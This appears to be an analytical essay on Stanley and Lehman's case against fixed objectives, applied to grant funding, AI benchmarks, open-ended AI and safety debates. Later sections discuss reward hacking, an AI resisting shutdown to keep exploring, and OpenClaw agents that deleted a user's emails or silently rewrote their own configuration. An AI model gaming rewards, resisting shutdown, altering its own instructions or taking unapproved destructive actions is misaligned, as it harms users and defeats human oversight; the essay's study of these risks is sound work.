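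The NIH does not give researchers its individual reviewers' scores, so outsiders cannot repeat the test there. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) instead asked scientists which projects they would choose. They recruited biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants, showed them real project summaries with invented sets of thirty scores, and had them rank four projects at a time. On average, the scientists accepted an average score 0.1 points worse in return for an increase of 1 in the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. In the example above, B's variance is 6.25 and A's is zero. If the same rate applied to a difference that large, B's spread would make up for about 0.6 points, slightly more than the half-point by which it trails, so B would rank above A.

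Scientists ranking projects close to their own field had a stronger preference for divisive projects than those ranking unfamiliar work. This is a little surprising, since Boudreau and colleagues had found in 2016 that reviewers give lower scores to proposals in their own area and to highly novel ones. When Carson and colleagues cut the budget in a second experiment, participants dropped the divisive projects first, but they added few of them when the budget was larger. Applying the specialists' preferences would reverse about 10 per cent of funding decisions when money is tight. The experiment shows that many successful scientists share Stanley and Lehman's taste, but it does not show that the taste is right.

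### How much of the disagreement is noise

Disagreement between reviewers is a useful signal to a funder only if it reflects something about the proposal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, measuring how far each reviewer's score was from the application's average. Differences between applications accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in disagreement, while lasting habits of individual reviewers, such as harshness, accounted for only 3 per cent. They could not explain 55 per cent of the variation.

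The 24 per cent gives the book some support, since some applications do divide reviewers more than others. They might do so because they are daring or because they are badly written, and there is no way to know which from the scores. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge to agree more than general panel members, but they agreed slightly less, which fits Stanley's view that disagreement begins at the edge of knowledge. Still, a funder that chose applications only because reviewers disagreed about them would be choosing largely by chance.

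Panels may be better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing the best ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the top scorers. The gap is partly due to the researchers' decision to count scores from 1.0 to 1.9 as fundable and from 2.0 to 5.0 as unfundable, since two reviewers who both admired a proposal could easily give it scores in different categories.

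One response is to let the panel remove weak applications and use another method for the rest. Barnett and colleagues describe a scheme that funds every application reviewers agree is excellent, then draws lots among those that split the panel but won some high scores. Some funders already give each reviewer a wildcard, often called a golden ticket, which secures funding for one application whatever the others think. Stanley suggests giving reviewers very few votes and making each one decisive, or asking whether they would give up something of their own to see a rival's project go ahead. A golden ticket comes closest to the book's idea, because it lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel without rewarding disagreement for its own sake. A lottery has the advantage that winners and losers differ only by luck, so a funder that follows both groups can learn what its money achieved.

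### Freedom from deliverables

The evidence better supports the book's complaint about deliverables. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds people rather than projects, tolerates early failure and lets scientists change direction. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and aims set in advance. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved more often into new lines of research. However, the institute also chooses its scientists carefully and gives them prestige, and even a well-matched comparison cannot completely separate the effects of selection and prestige from those of freedom.

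Its scientists had also already done outstanding work, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of giving everyone the same freedom. That fits Stanley's trust in trained specialists.

The NIH has also tried to support riskier work through four awards for "high-risk, high-reward" research, which depend partly on the applicant's career stage (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023). Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* argues for bolder funding and recommends limited lotteries. It considers programmes like the NIH's too small to matter and says there is no evidence yet that they fund different projects from the ordinary system.

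### Apollo as a counterexample

Some large projects have reached exactly the goal their funders announced. One was Apollo, which according to Aerospace America was the largest technology project the United States had undertaken, surpassing the Panama Canal and the Manhattan Project. Kingcnut called the landing a modest objective. Kingcnut was judging with hindsight, but the record from before the landing gives that judgement some support.

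NASA's planners had settled on a crewed Moon landing in 1959, almost two years before Kennedy's speech, as the programme to follow the first American flights into space. In 1961 the White House asked which space goal would let the country beat the Soviet Union. According to The New Atlantis, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the Americans had a "sporting chance" of being first to send a rocket to or around the Moon and an "excellent chance" of being first to land a crew. Kennedy therefore picked a goal that a leading engineer had already judged within reach, an assurance no oncologist could have given him about curing cancer.

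Von Braun, who wanted to build the rockets, was forecasting the outcome of a race, and his answer did not list the missing steps. It shows that people can sometimes recognise a reachable goal in advance, and that a large project built around one can then work. The NASA planners' reasons for choosing the Moon also complicate the contrast between objectives and exploration. John Logsdon describes their task as choosing the objective that would best help them explore the full range of problems in space flight. They chose the Moon partly because getting there would require such exploration.

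### Universities, companies and start-ups

Stanley has worked in all three, and in the 2025 interview he describes the trade-offs between them. University researchers have no company targets and can work on some things without anyone's support. PhD students will stay with a risky project for years, because leaving early means losing the degree. But professors spend much of their time asking for money, and in AI they have far less computing power than companies do.

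In his account, companies set up exploratory labs to protect themselves from a newcomer with a radically different idea. In good years the labs get real freedom. When money is tight, investors ask how the research will pay, and the chief executive passes the question down. Managers may still say they want basic research, but they review staff every year and give bonuses and promotions for helping the company. Researchers notice this and choose safer work, often without being told to. They also face social pressure, because a team whose risky idea still doesn't work after a year has to eat lunch beside colleagues whose projects do.

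A start-up's risky idea is its whole business, so it doesn't look bad beside a more successful department. Its investors can spread their risk over many companies. But a start-up has less money and is in constant danger of running out. Stanley thinks even a billionaire patron would not create ideal conditions for research, since a new institution has no equipment or reputation to attract good people. His interviewer, Samuel Arbesman, adds that a patron's interests and fortunes can change.

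Stanley wants companies to protect part of their research from these incentives and to set constraints for it instead of objectives. For example, an AI lab can exclude finger painting unless someone explains how it relates to AI, without deciding what its researchers must discover. Arbesman gives the example of Xerox PARC, a research centre whose broad aim was to build the office of the future. Such a vague aim resembles the "good song" in Hertzmann's criticism, and whether to call it a constraint or an objective is largely a matter of wording.

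Stanley thinks the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is well placed to experiment with how it chooses projects and sets the size of grants, because it is a public body with no profits to protect. He warns that a trial with $100,000 would be too small to be a serious test. His account of company labs is one researcher's testimony, but the case for experiments at the NSF doesn't depend on it. Barnett and colleagues' result went against an idea he favours, which is a good reason to run such experiments.

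### Judging AI research by its tests

The book's last chapter is about AI research, Stanley and Lehman's own field. AI researchers usually judge a new algorithm by testing whether it beats existing ones on benchmarks, which are standard test problems, or by proving a guarantee about it, for example that it will eventually find the best solution. Stanley and Lehman object to making either the main criterion, because an algorithm that does badly on both may contain the idea behind a much better one. They would rather ask, in de Vladar's paraphrase, whether an algorithm leads people to think of new algorithms.

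In the interview, Stanley uses neural networks as his example. In the 1980s and 1990s many researchers thought they were a dead end, and other statistical methods were in fashion, but a few people kept working on them. If the field had backed only the methods with the best scores, it would have dropped them. But a benchmark also helped to bring them back. In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, by a wide margin, and much of the field changed course. Test scores became a good guide to the idea only after it had matured. Lehman and Stanley similarly suggest exploring with novelty search first and then refining with an objective.

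By 2025 Stanley thought the leading AI companies had converged too much on large language models and on the benchmarks used to rank them. He feared a local optimum, the kind of dead end that trapped the maze robots. He said that escaping it might mean going back a few steps rather than starting over. He also conceded that the current approach was still producing results.

For years, language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and a high score seemed remote. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. That December, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with much more computing power.

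Stanley's objection to such tests would apply even if scores kept rising. In the Lux Capital interview, he says that a high score creates nothing new and that people remember earlier generations for what they made, not for their test scores. Systems that developers select by test scores may therefore become good at known kinds of problems without getting better at finding new ones, but he offers no evidence that this has happened.

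Some evaluators now give a model one long real-world task and describe what it does. AI as Normal Technology calls these "open-world evaluations" and argues that they can reveal things benchmarks cannot, even though many are single runs, often conducted by the model's developer. They fit Stanley's argument better than benchmark rankings do, because an observer can notice an interesting failure. They would lose some of that value if developers began training models to pass them.

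## The book's ideas in the debate over goal-directed AI, 2017 to 2026

### Open-endedness as a research programme

Stanley and Lehman proposed studying open-endedness instead of chasing benchmark scores. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of things without a final goal. In *Open-endedness* (2017), Stanley, Lehman and Soros called open-endedness a grand challenge for computer science that almost nobody had heard of. A machine-learning program finishes when it has solved its problem or got stuck. Evolution, seen as an algorithm, produced photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence in a single run that has lasted billions of years, and nobody had programmed anything like it.

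The essay says that methods such as novelty search stop producing anything interesting within days. In a maze, the walls that help novelty search find the exit also limit the places it can reach, so it eventually runs out of discoveries. To keep going, a process must create new problems as well as new solutions, as the evolution of trees did by making it possible for giraffes to live on high leaves. Jonathan Brant and Stanley applied this idea in an algorithm that evolves mazes and maze-solving robots together. A maze or robot can reproduce only if it meets a minimal requirement involving the other population. The essay suggests that, with enough computing power and a billion years, the algorithm might produce mazes the size of the solar system. Stanley and colleagues doubt that this would be open-ended in the fullest sense, which is reasonable because the algorithm would still produce only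 mazes and robots that solve them.

They suggested that open-endedness might be a path to AI, since evolution produced human intelligence, and that it might also be part of intelligence itself, since people invent new problems as well as solving old ones. Stanley's later claims about superintelligence grew out of the second idea.

Stanley led an open-endedness team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, where he and Lehman worked on using a language model to suggest promising changes to existing programs. In 2025 he joined Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI-run laboratories, and hired Lehman. According to Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), its open-endedness team has nine people. Lehman says in it that Uber and OpenAI had treated open-endedness as "an interesting side quest".

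The profile is company publicity, but it shows that the programme now includes work towards specific goals. The team's projects include RNA medicines and light-emitting crystals called quantum dots. One member, David D'Ambrosio, says that "a grounded goal helps you focus the research", because work in real laboratories exposes assumptions that hold only in toy problems. The team's standard tools, quality-diversity algorithms, also combine exploration with a score. For example, a search for the best restaurant in San Francisco might return the highest-rated one in each neighbourhood at each price.

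### A missed goal and a misleading success

The book's criticism of objectives resembles a common worry in AI safety, but the two concern opposite failures. In the book, a search that pursues an objective fails to reach it, as when the maze robot gets stuck in a cul-de-sac. Safety researchers worry about a system that scores very well on its objective in a way its designers did not want. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might learn to puncture its own bag so that it can keep collecting the same dirt for ever.

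Wider exploration gets the robot out of the cul-de-sac, but it also makes the vacuum cleaner more likely to discover the trick with the bag. Even if the book's thesis is right, abandoning ambitious objectives does not solve the problem of badly specified ones, and an AI could still do harm by pursuing a modest goal too well.

### Creativity against control

Open-ended search has its own specification problem. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. The designer of an open-ended system sets up conditions and hopes that something good will emerge, which Ecoffet and colleagues compare to regulating an economy. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents want. These can differ widely. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction but produced people who want food and sex and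 use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues think this drift is partly good. Much of what people value, including art and justice, would disappear if people devoted themselves to having as many descendants as possible. The standard cautionary tale in AI safety is about a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips because its goal is to make them. An agent that could question the incentives that shaped it, as humans have, might be able to abandon such a goal.

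The comparison with humans is less comforting for an AI's designers, who are in evolution's position. People approve of their escape from evolution's incentives because they are the ones who escaped, but an AI that outgrew its training might come to value things that leave no room for its makers. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise this and treat it as an open question whether such agents would share human values or respect people's moral worth. The 2017 essay was more hopeful, suggesting that it might be easier to create an artificial world in which "gentle cooperation naturally flourishes" than to define human values mathematically.

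People's attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia devastated wildlife without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The breeders succeeded by repeatedly selecting for a specific trait, which is close to pursuing a modest objective. Their success shows that people can shape what an open-ended process has already produced, but not that they can steer the process itself.

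Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, novelty search would have to find as many robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. In another, researchers would copy an open-ended system partway through a run and see how far the copies diverge.

### Situations nobody trained for

In January 2025, Lehman and Stanley returned to evolution to explain why AI systems fail in unfamiliar situations. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) uses the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can put odds on, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have estimated the probability of its invention, because anyone who thought of the wheel would already have invented it.

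Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, usually on the assumption that the world it will work in matches the one it trained in. Developers collect many situations, add others they can imagine, and train one system to handle them all, a strategy Lehman and colleagues call "anticipate-and-train". Evolution instead uses "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different ways of living, and unforeseen events eliminate those that don't suit the new conditions. Zebra mussels that travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks thrived in waters where their ancestors had never lived. Lehman and colleagues find it hard to imagine a self-driving car doing as well in Britain after training only in the United States.

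Training harder on the expected situations may make a system less reliable elsewhere, since it can come to depend on assumptions that hold only in those situations. Copies of a system also share its weaknesses. If a company puts hundreds of identical cars on the road, the same rare weather could make them all fail on the same day.

The mussels, however, are another success story, and the argument is incomplete without the animals that died in the ballast tanks or soon after leaving them. Diversify-and-filter makes life as a whole robust by letting individuals and species fail, and testing cars this way would mean accepting many failures. Lehman and colleagues suggest training varied solutions and eliminating those that fail unusual test cases, but a person or a language model still has to think of the cases.

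Language models also pose a difficulty for the argument, because they handle a vast range of requests despite the supposed blind spot. Lehman and colleagues grant this and attribute it to the breadth of the training data. They cite the ARC puzzles as a sign of what was missing, though OpenAI's o3 had already done well on them when the paper appeared. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses the same argument to reach a more moderate conclusion, that optimisation suits problems that can be defined, open-ended search suits unforeseen ones, and adaptation needs both.

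### Stanley's debate with Liron Shapira

Stanley made his boldest claims about AI in a debate with Liron Shapira, a podcast host and member of the campaign group PauseAI. Doom Debates published it in January 2025 as *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead*.

Stanley expects superintelligence to be open-ended, following interests rather than organising itself around goals. He thinks creativity is the most distinctive feature of human intelligence, so an AI far beyond human ability must have it too. Shapira expects a super-optimiser, a system exceptionally good at achieving whatever outcome it aims for. An AI could be both, since people explore and also pursue goals, and Shapira asked whether an open-ended AI might also far exceed humans at optimisation. Stanley said no. He thinks the difficulty of foreseeing future stepping stones limits any optimiser, and that humans may already be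 near the limit, though he was unsure how near.

Shapira thinks a superintelligence in the nineteenth century could have skipped vacuum tubes and gone straight to a modern electronic computer. Stanley replied that it would have better hypotheses than ours but would still have to test them, and so would have to discover technology step by step.

Stanley is right that reasoning alone cannot settle every question about how materials behave. But an AI may need fewer experiments than people did, or different ones. If it needed a hundredth as many, the practical result would be close to what Shapira fears. Relay computers showed that vacuum tubes were not indispensable either. Shapira's version, in which the machine works on the first attempt, goes much further and has no comparable support.

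Stanley thought open-ended AI could be dangerous in its own way. He declined to give a probability of catastrophe, saying that his estimate changed from day to day but was never zero. Concern about the risks was a large part of why he had stopped doing AI research, which he resumed at Lila later that year. His main worry was that people who expect an optimiser will prepare for the wrong danger. He tentatively suggested that humans should approve major decisions, which would work only if the AI accepted a refusal. For example, an AI would need permission to use half of all available resources for an enormous particle accelerator.

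Stanley's confidence about the nature of superintelligence is hard to reconcile with the Knightian paper, which he co-wrote and published the same month. In its closing remarks on safety, the paper warns that the reality of machines much smarter than people is likely to surprise researchers, whatever they now believe, and this warning applies to Stanley's forecast as much as to Shapira's.

### Would an AI with interests resist shutdown?

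Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Computing power, money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might seek them whether its goal was to make paperclips or cure malaria. Stanley told Shapira that he did not expect a superintelligence to behave this way. He said it would have many interests, and extreme action for one of them, such as enslaving humanity to reach Pluto, would prevent it from pursuing the others.

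That is a reasonable argument that an AI wouldn't sacrifice everything to a single project, but it doesn't show that the AI wouldn't seek resources in general. Suppose it has a hundred interests. A trip to Pluto serves one of them, while electricity and laboratories serve all hundred, and shutdown would end them all. The more interests it has, the more reason it has to protect its resources and keep running. This is true even if it has no final goal, as long as it prefers to keep exploring and understands that it can't explore while it is off.

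Some open-ended systems would not meet those conditions. Novelty search compares each behaviour with earlier ones and does not predict its own future, so it has no preference about whether it keeps running. An AI that chose each step because it seemed interesting at the time, without planning ahead, might also lack that preference. But the superintelligence Stanley describes devises and tests hypotheses better than people do. An agent that can plan a long series of experiments can probably also work out what would interrupt it. Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on how much it cares about continuing and what else it values, such as human consent.

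Evolutionary methods could lead to the same behaviour without any planning. Diversify-and-filter keeps whatever persists, so if developers applied it to AI systems competing in the open world, they would select for systems that are hard to remove. Developers could instead choose the survivors themselves, as dog breeders do, but this would bring back an objective.

None of this shows that power-seeking is inevitable. In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as turntrout, discusses an earlier debate among prominent AI scientists. He argues that they should have considered how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best course, or that the agent learns to seek it, given its environment and likely objectives. Answering that for Stanley's AI would require specifying how it weighs its interests over time, which the exchange about Pluto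 did not do.

### Approving a system that keeps changing

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, also treat open-endedness as a distinct danger. Their paper first appeared as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* and took its present title for a 2026 conference. They adopt a definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which relies on an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let E(t, s) be the expected error when someone who has watched the system until time t predicts what it will produce at a later time s. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

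- Novelty: for any t and any later s, there is a still later time u at which E(t, u) > E(t, s). Someone who stops watching will eventually face products that are harder to predict.
- Learnability: for any times t < s < u, E(s, u) < E(t, u). Someone who watches for longer makes better predictions.

Random static on a television is not open-ended in this sense, because watching more of it does not help anyone predict it.

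Suppose an inspector approves the system at time t because its expected harm is below some threshold. Later products will be less familiar, and one may exceed the threshold. This is a good argument against relying on a single inspection. It does not show that harm will follow, since a program that composed endlessly varied songs could meet both conditions, novelty and learnability, and remain harmless. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions alone do not imply misalignment. The learnability condition is also somewhat reassuring, because an inspector who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. They propose safeguards that include continual testing, limits on how much each product may differ from the last, and restrictions on real-world actions.

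Sheth and colleagues' examples are less convincing. An agent built with OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, began deleting the user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. By their own account, the agent was still pursuing its task, so it was a goal-directed system that had lost a constraint. Another OpenClaw agent, which is closer to their concern, set up a nightly routine that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

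They also argue that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. As evidence, they report that OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days and that an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its library of add-ons. These figures show that OpenClaw's security did not keep up with its growth, but not that the trade-off is unavoidable. A better monitoring tool, for example, could make a system safer without making it slower or less inventive.

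### Ambitious goals in 2026

By late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for a decade or more. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and in October published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The results solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from one prompt to one agent.

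OpenAI had announced ten earlier results by the start of August. According to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company had used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, on problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each problem.

OpenAI was not testing the book, so we can only infer what these results mean for its thesis. Shapira's side could say that AI aimed at these goals and reached them after people had tried and failed. That is strong evidence against Stanley's claim that no AI will far exceed humans at optimisation, at least in mathematics. The ten earlier results are also a problem for the book's thesis, because people who had made no progress for a decade evidently did not know the steps.

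A defender of the book could answer that years of direct effort had failed, and that the missing stepping stone was the language model, which researchers did not develop to solve these problems. This repeats the vacuum-tube argument and is just as hard to refute. A better reply is that a mathematician can check whether a proof is correct but has no reliable measure of how close a failed attempt came. Finding a proof therefore does not require the steady climb towards a goal that the book criticises.

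OpenAI's project as a whole also looks rather like the book's treasure hunt. Each attempt had a definite objective, but the company did not depend on solving any particular problem. If each group of manuscripts answers one problem, about 9 per cent of the attempts produced a published result. Readers can learn little about the odds from a list of successes unless they also know the number of attempts. As Willison pointed out, OpenAI did not give that number for its ten earlier results.

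Results in mathematics cannot show whether a superintelligence could do without experiments, because proofs don't require any. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more relevant test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

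Stanley's side could take this as a sign that a clear target and plenty of computing power are not enough to produce a new idea. Thomas Sheppard, a member of Stanley's team, says in the Lila profile that existing systems show some incremental creativity but that "transformative creativity" probably needs another breakthrough. Shapira's side could reply that none of these models is a superintelligence and that the test covers only one invention. The people who devised the human method were presumably trying to improve training too, so having an objective did not stop them from inventing it.

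The Epoch test cannot show whether the objective held the models back, because it did not include a group without one. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments compared searches with and without an objective. An equivalent test would give the same models the same budget, tell half of them to explore whatever seemed interesting, and compare the training methods that the two halves produced.
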